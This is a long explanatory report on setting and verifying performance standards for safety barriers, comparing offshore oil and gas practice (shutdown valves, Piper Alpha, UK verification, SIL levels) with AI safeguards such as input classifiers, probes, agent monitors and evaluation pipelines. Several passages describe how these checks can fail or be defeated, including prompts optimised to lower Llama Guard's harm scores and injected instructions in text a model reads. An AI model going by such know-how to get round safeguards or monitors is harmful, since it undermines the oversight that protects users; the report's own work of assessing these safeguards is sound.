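# Verifying probabilistic AI safeguards against minimum performance standards

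## Safety barriers, performance standards and AI safeguards

A safety barrier stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. It can be equipment, a task that one person performs, or a drill that a whole crew carries out. Oil platforms, chemical plants and mines depend on barriers, and over several decades these industries have developed a routine in which each barrier has an owner and a written minimum standard, and someone other than the owner checks that the barrier meets it. Companies that develop AI models now depend on barriers too. They use software to block dangerous requests, monitor models as they work, and help decide whether a new model may go on sale. This software gets some cases wrong even when nothing has broken, and how many it gets wrong depends on the inputs people give it. It is an open question whether anyone can hold such software to a minimum standard and check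 it as an inspector checks a valve.

*Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook by the Energy Institute and CCPS, the American chemical industry's centre for process safety, sets three requirements for a barrier. It must be able to do its job on its own, be independent of the other barriers on the same path to an accident, and be auditable. Independence means that no single cause, such as a power cut, can defeat several barriers at once (a common-cause failure). A barrier that has to act, such as a sprinkler but not a fireproof wall, must also be able to detect the condition and decide what to do. *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management* (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020) reports that companies commonly make the mistake of listing fire and gas detection as a barrier, although detection alone cannot stop an accident.

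A performance standard is the written minimum for a barrier, together with the test that shows whether the barrier meets it. The CCPS definition covers what the barrier does, how reliably it does it, how much of the time it is in service and whether it survives the accident it is meant to control. Norway's offshore regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, also asks for robustness, which its *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) explains as the ability to cope with situations slightly different from those the designers planned for.

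The barrier owner is the named person or role accountable for whether the barrier meets its standard. ICMM's *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2022), from the international association of mining companies, divides this responsibility further, with owners for the accident scenario, each critical control (ICMM's term for the barriers that matter most) and each checking activity. ICMM counts something as a control only if its performance is specified, observable, measurable and auditable. Training, supervision and written procedures do not meet this test, even when they help. UK offshore law has a similar category, the safety-critical element, which is a part of an installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. Under the CCPS definition, parts of a computer program can also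 be safety-critical elements.

### A valve and a classifier

A riser is the pipe that brings oil or gas up from a seabed pipeline to a platform. An emergency shutdown valve in the riser cuts the platform off from the pipeline when something goes wrong. A classifier is a model that labels a text, for example as harmful or harmless, by comparing a score with a threshold. An input classifier labels each request to a chatbot before the chatbot answers.

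| | Riser shutdown valve | Input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Oil or gas in the pipeline, which could feed a fire on the platform | Dangerous abilities in the model, such as help with making a weapon |
| Demand | A leak, a fire or another emergency | A harmful request |
| Working | The valve closes in time and holds back the flow | The request scores above the threshold and the service refuses it |
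| Acting without cause | The valve closes and production stops | The service refuses a harmless request |
| How failure shows | In timed closures and leak tests, or in an emergency when the flow continues | In tests with harmful requests; in real use, often not at all |

A demand is an occasion when the barrier has to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not. For the valve, failure has a fairly exact meaning. *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Goff, 2016) lists four forms: the valve fails to close, closes too slowly, leaks too much once closed, or has some other fault such as a leak to the open air. UK operators most commonly require the valve to close within 60 seconds. The law sets no fixed leak limit. Operators work it out from the size of leak that the platform could safely handle, according to *Riser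 emergency shut down valve (ESDV) leakage assessment*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They then set an alarm level at perhaps 25% of the limit, which starts an investigation, and an action level at perhaps 50%, beyond which they must repair the valve.

The valve spends nearly all its life open, and a seized valve looks just like a working one. Operators therefore run proof tests, which are periodic checks that a normally idle barrier still works. About two-thirds of the failures in Goff's survey were found in tests and a third in real use. He counted 68 failures in roughly 5,500 tests, a rate of 1.2% against an industry standard of 1%. The true rate was probably higher. Goff estimated the number of tests from an old count of valves, seven of the 29 companies he contacted did not reply, and reporting was sparse in the early years. In the visits behind HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency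 shut down valves*, inspectors had also found that some operators re-tested a failed valve until it passed and then carried on as before. They also found missing records and unclear lines of responsibility between the pipeline operator and the platform operator.

A classifier's standard is harder to write than a sixty-second limit, which can be checked with a stopwatch. The standard "refuses harmful requests" needs a definition of harmful and a set of examples that people have labelled with it. The nearest thing to a proof test is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguard. But a miss in real use leaves little trace, because the user gets an answer as in millions of other conversations and any harm happens later, somewhere else. Ownership can also be unclear, since one team may train the classifier, another set the threshold and a third decide what follows a flag.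 A barrier owner would have to answer for all three.

### Where AI safeguards sit

An input classifier first scores the user's request. If the score stays below the threshold, the main model begins to write, and an output classifier can read the answer as it appears and cut it off. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Others are probes, which are small programs that need little compute and read the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of practice among the forum's member companies, says that after a flag the service may block or change the reply, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer, and that in severe cases the developer may contact the police. A classifier that triggers no such response detects a problem without stopping it, like a gas detector that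 triggers no action.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of this kind built for live use, in which a probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. This adds 3.5% to the computation required, compared with 150% for an earlier design that used one classifier for every exchange. The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without acting on them, and its refusal rate was 0.05% of queries. By the CCPS rule, the probe and the larger classifier are closer to one barrier than two, because the larger classifier never sees what the probe lets through.

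A monitor watches an AI system's behaviour over time and can raise an alarm or stop the system. Monitors matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Copying a file and then opening a network connection may be data theft, even though each action is usually harmless on its own. A monitor can therefore check the whole sequence of actions, and sometimes the model's written reasoning, before the agent is allowed to continue. It works as a preventive barrier only if it raises the alarm before the data is sent out, though a later alarm still helps the investigation.

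An evaluation pipeline runs before release. It consists of tasks for the model, an environment in which the model attempts them, graders that mark the attempts, and a rule that turns the marks into a decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages. Developers first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A demand on this barrier occurs when a model really is dangerous, which happens a few times a year, whereas demands on a classifier occur daily. Each miss is correspondingly more serious, because the developer may release the model without the classifiers it needed, leaving one fewer barrier against every later harmful request.

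### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Recall is the share of harmful cases a safeguard catches. The miss rate, the share it lets through, is the classifier's version of the probability of failure on demand. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases the safeguard wrongly flags.

A single classifier can have many pairs of recall and false-alarm rates, because its owner can move the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.6, it flags 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.3, it flags 99% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but any threshold works this way. Lowering it increases both recall and false alarms without improving the classifier.

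Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. If a service has 10 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful conversations. At the 0.6 threshold, the classifier catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. At the 0.3 threshold, it catches 99 harmful conversations but raises about 200,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at 95% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000.

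With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the share of alerts that are real is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for AI agents, includes this calculation for a monitor built on a language model. Recall was 95.4%, the false-positive rate was 5.6%, and 8.1% of the test cases were bad, so about 60% of the alerts were real. The paper treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, which seems high for an agent in ordinary use. If one run in a thousand went wrong, less than 2% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A second monitor, which matched fixed patterns, had a recall of 86% but a false-positive rate of 78%, so it would look like a fair substitute if the two were compared on recall alone.

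A performance standard for such a safeguard must therefore limit both error rates, because a classifier can achieve perfect recall by flagging everything or avoid all false positives by flagging nothing. The standard also has to fit what happens after an alarm. If the service blocks the conversation, 10,000 people with ordinary questions get a refusal. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the reviewers need more than 800 hours to find 95 real cases, and tired reviewers will miss some of those.

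### Who checks, and what the check covers

Assurance is the operator's own testing and maintenance. On the platform, a technician closes the valve, times the closure and measures the leak. Verification is an independent party's check that the barrier meets its standard and that the operator's assurance works. According to HSE's *Verification*, UK offshore operators must have a scheme in which an independent competent person does this throughout the life of the installation. Usage varies between industries, and ICMM also counts a company's own monitoring as verification. The offshore definition is stricter and suits AI better, because a developer that checks its own classifier has an interest in the result.

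Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a barrier meets a stated standard under stated conditions. A certificate for a shutdown valve shows compliance with a standard but does not guarantee how the valve will perform, as the trade magazine Chemical Engineering points out. To argue that the whole installation is safe, an operator writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Some AI developers have begun to document their safeguards in a similar way, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

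The stated conditions matter a great deal for a classifier because the cases it handles in use can differ from those it was tested on, which is called distribution shift. If a chatbot for the general public becomes popular with virology students, for example, many more harmless questions will resemble harmful ones, and the false-positive rate will probably rise even though the software has not changed. The mix of cases can have a large effect on measured performance. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI model will read. The detector caught 86.2% of original malicious records and 99.9% of synthetic ones, so its overall recall of 94.8% would have been different with another mixture of the two.

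A probe reads one model's internal activations, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model. A test of the old probe on the old version is then weak evidence of how the retrained probe will perform on the new one.

Finally, the attackers can change. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta publishes, on a set that included text the researchers had optimised to lower the classifier's estimate of harm. Recall was lower than in tests where the attacks took no account of the classifier. A standard based on those easier tests would overstate how well the classifier performs against anyone who has studied it.

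Physical barriers are probabilistic too. Valves corrode and stick, more than one in a hundred fails its test, and the Norwegian regulator warns that technical systems may fail in situations that nobody defined beforehand. Industry still certifies and uses valves, with a known failure rate and a scheduled next test. A failure rate above zero therefore cannot be what sets AI safeguards apart. The difference, if there is one, may be how fast the failure rate can change, that adversaries search for failures, or only that AI developers have had less practice.

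## How high-hazard industries set and check standards for barriers

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that the night crew had started a pump without knowing that a maintenance team had removed its relief valve. Gas escaped through the loosely fitted cover in the valve's place. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew had set them to manual to protect divers in the water. The heat then burst the gas pipelines to neighbouring platforms, and gas from these fed the fire. Piper Alpha had barriers against such a fire, but some were out of action that night and nobody on board knew about all of them.

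Britain already had a certification scheme, set up in 1971 after the loss of the drilling rig Sea Gem. It was modelled on ship classification, in which an outside society inspects a ship against the society's rules. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) describes how the Department of Energy, then the regulator, appointed six Certifying Authorities to judge whether installations were fit for purpose. Operators chose which authority to use and paid it, and the department audited the authorities' work. Serious problems still arose. Designers at first used methods from the Gulf of Mexico that did not suit the North Sea, and too many structures cracked from metal fatigue. One floating platform operated without the equipment that would have detected a crack right through its critical members. Its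 designers had advised the operator about this, but the operator did not understand why it mattered.

After Cullen's report, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) became the regulator, and no installation could operate without a safety case that the regulator had accepted. Cullen left certification in place for the time being, but HSE later replaced it with verification, which regulations of 1996 made compulsory. The operator now has to vouch for the competence of the checkers, as the regulator had done under certification. Mostly the same firms did the checking, since the four main verifiers in 2017 had all been Certifying Authorities, but their task changed. A Certifying Authority judged whether an installation was fit, whereas a verifier judges whether each barrier on it is suitable for the accidents that could happen there.

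### The UK scheme, from hazard to finding

UK law places the duties on the owner or operator of an installation, known as the duty holder. The duty holder starts with the major accident hazards of its own installation, such as a gas leak near the compressors or a collision with a supply ship, because a generic list can miss an important one. The drilling rig Interocean 2 sank while being moved, at around the time of Piper Alpha. Its stability assessment covered damage from a ship collision, but the rig sank after the towline failed and shifting cargo sheared off the deck vents, which let seawater enter a very large central space. Testing the barriers on the assessors' list would not have helped, because the assessors had never considered this kind of accident.

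Next, the duty holder lists the safety-critical elements that prevent or limit each accident. HSE's *Effective implementation of offshore verification requirements* (2012), a collection of good practice from inspections in 2007–10, recommends a visible link from every accident scenario to its elements. It also recommends that the verifier review both the list and the method used to produce it. Some items get left out at this stage, and no one schedules tests for equipment that appears in neither the asset register nor the maintenance system. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, includes equipment missing from either one among its worrying signs for ageing offshore installations.

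Each element then needs a performance standard. Richardson and Bowker, in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide*, explain the five headings that UK industry guidance recommends for these standards. Four of them (functionality, reliability, availability and survivability) match the CCPS definition of a performance standard. The fifth, interaction, covers the other elements that the barrier depends on.

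Richardson and Bowker, who wrote such standards for the engineering consultancy Atkins, warn against confusing design standards with operational standards. A design standard for a fire pump sets the flow and pressure that the pump must deliver. An operational standard sets out how the crew will show, year after year, that the pump still delivers them. Some operators had kept using the design standard unchanged during operation, in at least one case for several years. Richardson and Bowker prefer a layout that shows side by side what the element must do, how the operator tests it, and how the verifier checks the operator. They found that verification and the performance standards were entirely separate activities at some companies.

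The duty holder and the verifier also agree on a written scheme of examination, which sets what the verifier will examine and how often. The verifier may inspect the equipment, watch a test or read the maintenance records. For a new or modified system, the verifier starts earlier, by reviewing the design and attending the commissioning tests. Reviewing the operator's assurance matters because the verifier can watch only a small share of the crew's tests.

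The duty holder must by law act on the verifier's findings and record the outcome. HSE recommends setting a deadline for each remedy and escalating any finding that the engineers cannot resolve to senior management. A verifier who remains dissatisfied can issue a letter of reservation. According to Potter and Holroyd, such a letter could count as a significant change to the case for safety, and after a significant change the duty holder must resubmit the safety case to the regulator. The duty holder must also consider the verifier's comments and then state in the safety case that its barriers and maintenance are suitable.

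Responsibilities are fairly clear on paper. The duty holder owns the barriers and is legally responsible for them. Its technical authorities (senior engineers, each responsible for a field such as structures or electrical systems) judge whether the elements in their field are still suitable and report to management. The verifier is accountable for its findings but cannot make repairs or order a platform to stop operating. The regulator accepts the safety case, carries out inspections, and can serve enforcement notices.

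The weak point is that the duty holder chooses and pays the verifier, who may worry that being strict will lose them the next contract. HSE recommends independent audits of the scheme, including the competence of both teams, and on large projects it wants the verifier to report directly to the duty holder as well as to the contractor. These measures help with competence and communication but do much less to reduce the verifier's financial dependence on the duty holder.

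### Norway and the impaired barrier

Section 5 of Norway's Management Regulations sets the rule on barriers, and it covers people and their actions as well as equipment. Havtil, the regulator formerly called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), explains in its guidelines that barriers must be independent of one another and that their performance requirements must be verifiable. Staff must know which barriers exist, what each is for and what performance it must reach. According to the PSA memorandum on barrier management, requirements need to be verifiable so that people can tell which elements are impaired or not working at all.

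This last demand changes the daily routine, because a verifier's report describes the barriers as they were at the last examination, but the person who approves today's welding job needs to know their state today. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) describes tools for different time scales. A status panel supports the daily planning and approval of work, other tools track threats that build up gradually, and verifications may be years apart. The crew also logs every inhibit and override, such as a gas alarm switched off during a job. A status panel could have shown Piper Alpha's night crew that a pump had no relief valve and that the fire pumps were on manual, if someone had entered both facts.

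### A sample standard for a shutdown valve

The example standard below is for a riser shutdown valve and does not come from a real operator. The closing time, failure rate and leakage levels follow the industry figures that Goff and HSE report, and the other figures are invented.

| Heading | Requirement | Operator's test | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: closing | Closes fully within 60 seconds of the signal | Timed closure every 6 months, with the first attempt recorded in seconds | Watches one closure a year |
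| Functionality: leakage | Stays below the safe limit calculated for this platform; investigation at 25% of the limit, repair at 50% | Leak test every 12 months | Reviews the calculation and the readings |
| Availability | Out of service for at most 2 days a year while the pipeline holds pressure | Log of overrides and repairs | Compares the log with maintenance records |
| Reliability | Fails in no more than 1% of tests | Count of failures across all the operator's similar valves | Checks that the count includes every failed first attempt |
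| Survivability | Closes and stays closed for 60 minutes in a fire | Yearly inspection of the fire protection | Reviews the design and inspects the protection |
| Interaction | Closes on a signal from the gas detectors, and when hydraulic pressure is lost | Yearly test of the whole loop, from detector to valve | Watches the test after any change to the system |
| Action on failure | Valve counts as impaired at once; risk assessment the same day; no return to service before the cause is known | Review of each failure by the technical authority | Reviews the repair and watches the retest |

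Reliability has to be measured across many valves, because two tests a year on one valve are too few to establish a failure rate of 1%. Some UK operators test every three months and others every twelve, and the average is about two tests a year. Goff also found valves that had gone three, four, seven and eight years without a test, although their operators' schedules required one sooner.

### One failed test

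Suppose that the valve took 38, 44 and 51 seconds to close in its last three tests. In the fourth it takes 68.

The technician has to write down 68 and leave the valve alone. In an emergency, the valve gets a single attempt to close after months of standing open, so the first closure in the test shows how it would have performed. If the technician opened and closed the valve a few times, or greased it, and then tested it again, it might well pass, because movement can free a sticking valve. Operators in Goff's survey had put 29 failed valves, more than a quarter of those he studied, back into service after such treatment. Nearly half of the valves that failed had failed before.

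The control room marks the valve as impaired, and the duty holder reports the failure to HSE. UK law requires a report for these valves whether they fail in a test or in real use. The technical authority and the installation's manager then carry out an operational risk assessment to decide whether the platform may keep working with a weakened barrier. Richardson and Bowker say this assessment should establish whether enough other barriers remain. They add that the right response is occasionally to shut down the whole installation or take some of the crew off it.

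In this case the valve still closes, but eight seconds late, and the platform could probably tolerate the extra flow. If the valve had stayed open, the pipeline could have fed any fire for hours, and the sensible response would have been to stop production through it and release the pressure.

Say the assessors allow 14 days, on condition that compensating measures are in place. The crew lowers the pressure in the pipeline, which reduces the amount of gas that could escape. Nobody may weld near the riser. The operator at the far end of the line keeps someone ready to close its own valve. Each of these measures now serves as a barrier, so each needs a named owner and a daily check. The assessors also set limits on operation, under which the flow must stop if a gas detector by the riser fails or the 14 days run out. Schedules slip and someone will ask for more time, so the standard should name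 the person who may grant it, preferably someone who is not responsible for production.

The maintenance team finds corrosion in the actuator, the device that moves the valve. Corrosion was the most commonly cited immediate cause in Goff's survey of operators, with 24 incidents, followed by seizure or sticking with 23. The team fits a new actuator, and the verifier watches the valve close in 36 seconds and pass its leak test. The temporary limits stay in place until then. The technical authority also orders a check of other valves with the same type of actuator, because whatever corroded this one may have corroded them too.

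The failure could have been predicted, because the earlier times had risen by about 6.5 seconds from test to test. A straight line through them put the fourth near 58 seconds, almost at the limit. An engineer who plotted the times would have serviced the valve before it failed. If the technician had recorded only "pass" for each of the three tests, the trend would not have been visible. Goff reports that in a later programme on ageing platforms, HSE's inspectors often found records with only a pass or a fail, and routinely found operators who waited for equipment to break before repairing it. A developer who tests each new version of a classifier can likewise record its recall or only whether it passed. Recording recall can reveal a decline while every version is still passing.

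### People and procedures

Many barriers depend on people. If a ship enters the 500-metre zone around a platform, a trained control-room operator has to carry out a set sequence of actions. *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (Bunn, Dunford and Marshall, 2025), by three HSE inspectors who specialise in human factors, uses this example to separate two parts of a barrier. The organisational part is the person with a defined role and competence, and the operational part is what that person does. Like ICMM, the inspectors give little credit to a barrier element without a performance standard.

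A performance standard for people looks different from one for a valve. Bunn and colleagues take six features from a 2016 guide by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. The standard should:

- fit a specific threat and define the goal;
- name who detects the problem, who decides, who acts and who supports them;
- set the competence that each of them needs;
- set the time to start and the time to finish;
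- define success, with tolerances;
- document how the operations that are critical to the barrier will run.

For a gas leak that requires someone to press the shutdown button, the standard might have the control-room operator decide without calling the manager. It might allow two minutes from the second gas alarm, a limit that Hauge and Øien also use as an example. The company could test this with unannounced drills, but they are a weaker test than timing a valve closure, because an operator who suspects a drill has no reason to hesitate over the cost of stopping production.

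A company can use safety-critical task analysis to find out what such a standard should contain. Analysts split a task into steps and work with the people who do the job to identify which errors are likely at each step and what makes them more likely, such as fatigue or a confusing screen. Bunn and colleagues point out that this produces most of what a performance standard needs. But companies tend to run the analysis as a separate project, often through outside consultants, and the people who manage barriers seldom get the results.

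The PSA regards a written procedure as an aid and counts only the person and the action as barrier elements. Hauge and Øien, however, count a procedure if someone needs it on the spot, for instance because the sequence of steps is too long to memorise. A procedure that counts as a barrier element gets its own standard, so someone has to keep it up to date and within reach.

Inspectors have found that standards for the people in a barrier lag well behind standards for its equipment. Most UK duty holders have performance standards for their hardware and mature arrangements for testing against them. Standards for people's roles are usually informal, and standards for their actions are generally missing. Most management systems do not explain how to write such standards. Norwegian inspectors found similar gaps even though Norway's regulations name these elements explicitly, so a legal requirement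 has not been enough to close them. Bunn and colleagues also criticise their own side, because HSE has had no consistent method for inspecting the human part of a barrier. Their account shows that the gap is common but gives no counts. For an AI developer, the human part includes the people who review a classifier's alarms, and a standard for the classifier alone would not cover them.

### Barriers against attackers

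Norway's rule on barriers applies to cyberattacks as well as accidents. Unlike damage from corrosion, a cyberattack has a target and timing chosen by the hacker. Øien, Jaatun and Thieme, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, worked with companies in the oil industry to develop a nine-step method for meeting the rule, which they set out in *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements* (2025).

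Most of the effort in this method goes into deciding what counts as a barrier. The user sorts each requirement in a security standard into one or more of three classes: normal operation, barriers, and factors that influence how well a barrier performs. For example, checking that a memory stick is free of malware before use is part of normal operation. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier. Testing and installing updates for that software in good time influences how well the barrier performs. Øien and colleagues applied the method to two parts of IEC 62443, the international standard for the security of industrial control systems. They found that 34 of 87 requirements in one part and 28 of 51 in the other related to barriers.

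The user then breaks each barrier down into equipment, people and actions, and selects the barriers that are relevant to the facility. Next, the user adds performance requirements, because security standards often require a measure to exist without specifying how well it must work. For example, IEC 62443 requires that a control system can make backups, and a performance requirement might add that the crew can restore the previous night's backup within four hours. This time limit may differ between zones of the same plant, depending on the risk in each. The user then meets the barrier requirements, with checks at regular intervals, and finally meets all the remaining security requirements.

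Performance standards for cybersecurity fit into existing practice fairly easily. The researchers describe two companies that already had 20 to 25 safety performance standards each and have added standards for cybersecurity. The companies used very different methods, so the project set out to provide a common one.

The method produces a checkable requirement, but the result of a check may not stay accurate. An inspector can time how long a backup takes to restore, and the time will probably be similar next month. But the share of malware that a scanner catches depends on the malware in the test, and malware writers can buy the scanner and revise their code until the scanner misses it. The interval between checks then has to depend on how quickly attackers adapt, which is much harder to estimate than a rate of corrosion.

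### Key Programme 3

Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected the maintenance of safety-critical elements across the UK's offshore industry. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, and in 2002 two people had died as a direct result of failures in the condition of installations. The inspection programme, Key Programme 3, covered 33 duty holders and nearly 100 installations, about 40% of those in UK waters. Powell (2008), the head of HSE's offshore division, summarised the results in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*.

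Inspectors graded each topic by colour. In HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, green meant compliance, amber an isolated failure or incomplete system, red a major failing, and white that the inspectors had no evidence. A team of three, normally two specialists from different fields and a regulatory inspector, awarded the colours. A central committee later read the reports and gave each installation one overall colour per topic, which made the grades more consistent, though they remained judgements. According to Powell, amber led to a letter to the operator, and red meant that HSE was considering enforcement.

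The trade magazine Offshore Technology reported that 58% of the installations were amber or red for the physical condition of the plant. It added that "16% of these" were red, which could mean 16% of all the installations or 16% of the 58%, about 9% of the total. Over roughly the same period, HSE served 18 notices that required an operator to make improvements or stop an activity. Chris Allen of Oil & Gas UK, the industry association, replied that HSE would have had a duty to close the installations if they had been unsafe. His argument was reasonable for the amber ratings, which covered isolated failures. Allen also accepted that operators had cut maintenance too far when prices were low.

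The inspectors also graded tests of individual systems, such as shutdown valves and ventilation dampers. Powell reports too little full-loop testing, in which the crew triggers the detector and confirms that the valve at the other end closes. Testing the detector and the valve separately can miss a fault in the wiring or logic between them. The ten mobile drilling rigs in the programme did better than other installations on most topics. But the inspectors still had serious concerns about several systems that had been issues at Piper Alpha, namely the doors and ventilation of the temporary refuge, where the crew shelters in an emergency, and the deluge systems that spray water on a fire.

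Many of the performance standards were poor. Some were generic and impossible to measure, and a company might use the same text on platforms with different equipment. Criteria for passing a test were often missing. Managers onshore therefore could not tell whether their barriers met the standard. This is worse than a failed test, which at least prompts a repair. Performance also varied widely between installations of the same company, even on management topics unrelated to the age of the equipment.

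UK law had required verification for eight years when the programme began, so these problems developed while independent verifiers were at work. Richardson and Bowker report that HSE concluded verification was not delivering the expected benefits. Key Programme 3 cannot show whether verification was still better than the old certificates of fitness, because HSE had no matching set of grades from the earlier period. The first programme in the series began in 2000, after verification had replaced certification.

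In July 2008 the government asked HSE to review the industry's progress, and the review appeared a year later. HSE's *Key programme final reports* records that its offshore division carried out the review with help from trade unions and industry associations. According to Energy Voice, an energy industry news site, the main findings were that operators had dealt with serious concerns such as fire doors and deluge systems, and that maintenance had improved, though ageing equipment remained a challenge. These findings call for some caution because the industry association's own progress report was a key part of the evidence, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry*. HSE's inspection reports and case studies did support that assessment. HSE also warned that the arrival of smaller operators and new maintenance software could interrupt the flow of information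 to senior managers, the safety magazine SHP reported.

Oil and gas leaks ought to measure safety more directly than inspectors' grades do, but the two sides described different trends in the same Offshore Technology article. HSE's Steve Walker said leaks were rising, while Allen said large leaks had fallen from 20 a year to four or five. Both could be right if small leaks increased as large ones became rarer.

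In 2017 Potter and Holroyd found that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date understanding of how an installation's barriers related to its particular hazards. They describe a pilot in which specialists from several fields read an installation's documents together, picked two or three related weaknesses and then asked its staff open-ended questions. In 2018 HSE raised concerns with the industry about stagnating safety performance, and it inspected a sample of operators again between January 2022 and October 2024, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025).

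### Buncefield and Macondo

Inspectors often rely on the operator's tests, which can miss critical defects. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people. The tank had a gauge that showed the fuel level in the control room and triggered alarms, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow if the level rose too high.

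The British regulators' 2011 account describes how both the gauge and the switch failed. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and the contractors never found the cause. When it stuck on the night of the accident, the alarms did not sound because they relied on the same gauge. The switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The supplier had not made this clear, the installers left the padlock off, and the switch did not work. A switch of this design can pass its test and stop working as soon as the tester releases the lever.

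The Macondo accident in April 2010 killed eleven people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed with a ram that should cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. Two control units could each trigger the ram automatically if the rig lost contact with it. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that both units had wiring faults. In one unit, the fault had drained a battery and disabled the unit. In the other, a valve had two electrical coils so that either could move it, but someone had wired them to work against each other. The emergency system powered both coils at once, so a test that powered one at a time would have missed the fault.

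According to the board, a second flat battery happened to leave only one coil with power, so this unit worked after all. The ram still failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside its blades. An earlier examination by the classification society Det Norske Veritas also blamed the buckled pipe but concluded that the ram had most likely closed more than a day later. Investigators disagreed about when the preventer had acted even though they could take it apart.

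Accident reports like these explain well how a barrier failed, but they are a poor guide to how often barriers fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a switch stops a tank from overflowing. These two accidents also don't test the UK's offshore scheme, since Buncefield was on land and Macondo was in American waters. After Macondo, the UK industry association told Parliament that verification made such a blowout less likely in British waters, and the European Union later required verification in its own waters. A verifier at Macondo might have insisted on testing the blowout preventer in its emergency mode, or might have accepted the same records as everyone else.

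The UK has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters were rare before then too, and the regulator, the law and the technology have all changed since. Tests provide evidence more often, if operators record the results honestly. In Norway, riser valves failed leak tests more often than closure tests, but in Goff's UK survey over three-quarters of the failures were valves that closed too slowly or not at all, and relatively few were leaks. Goff suspected that UK operators were under-reporting failed leak tests or recording them as failures to close.

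## How much testing a performance standard requires

A limit on failures is useful only if someone can show that a barrier stays within it. The sample standard for a riser valve allowed failure in 1% of tests, and the operator had to pool results from many valves to check even that. Checking a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about a hundred times as much evidence, and for some limits no feasible amount of testing is enough. The calculations below assume fixed conditions, with test cases drawn from the same mix as the cases in real use. If the mix changes or attackers adapt, all the results become weaker evidence of how often the barrier will fail.

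### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signalling. Under the standard, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much it must reduce a risk. The table combines failure bands from a poster by the manufacturer PR electronics with risk reductions from an overview by IEC (2022), which publishes the standard.

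| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, where demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

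If a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, would reduce that to about once in 800 years.

HSE draws the line between occasional and frequent demands at one a year, and a classifier for a public chatbot faces far more. With 100 harmful conversations a day and a miss rate of 1%, it would fail about once a day, roughly 4,000 times too often for SIL 1 on the hourly scale. But that scale suits machines on which a single failure can kill, whereas most missed requests probably lead to no harm. The miss rate per harmful request is a better measure for a classifier. On that measure, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

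A miss rate under 1% would not be enough to make a classifier a SIL 2 system. The standard also covers how people specify, build and maintain a system, because many failures aren't caused by worn parts. IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents in which more than 60% of the primary causes were present before the system entered service. Faulty specifications alone accounted for 44%.

### Hidden failures and proof tests

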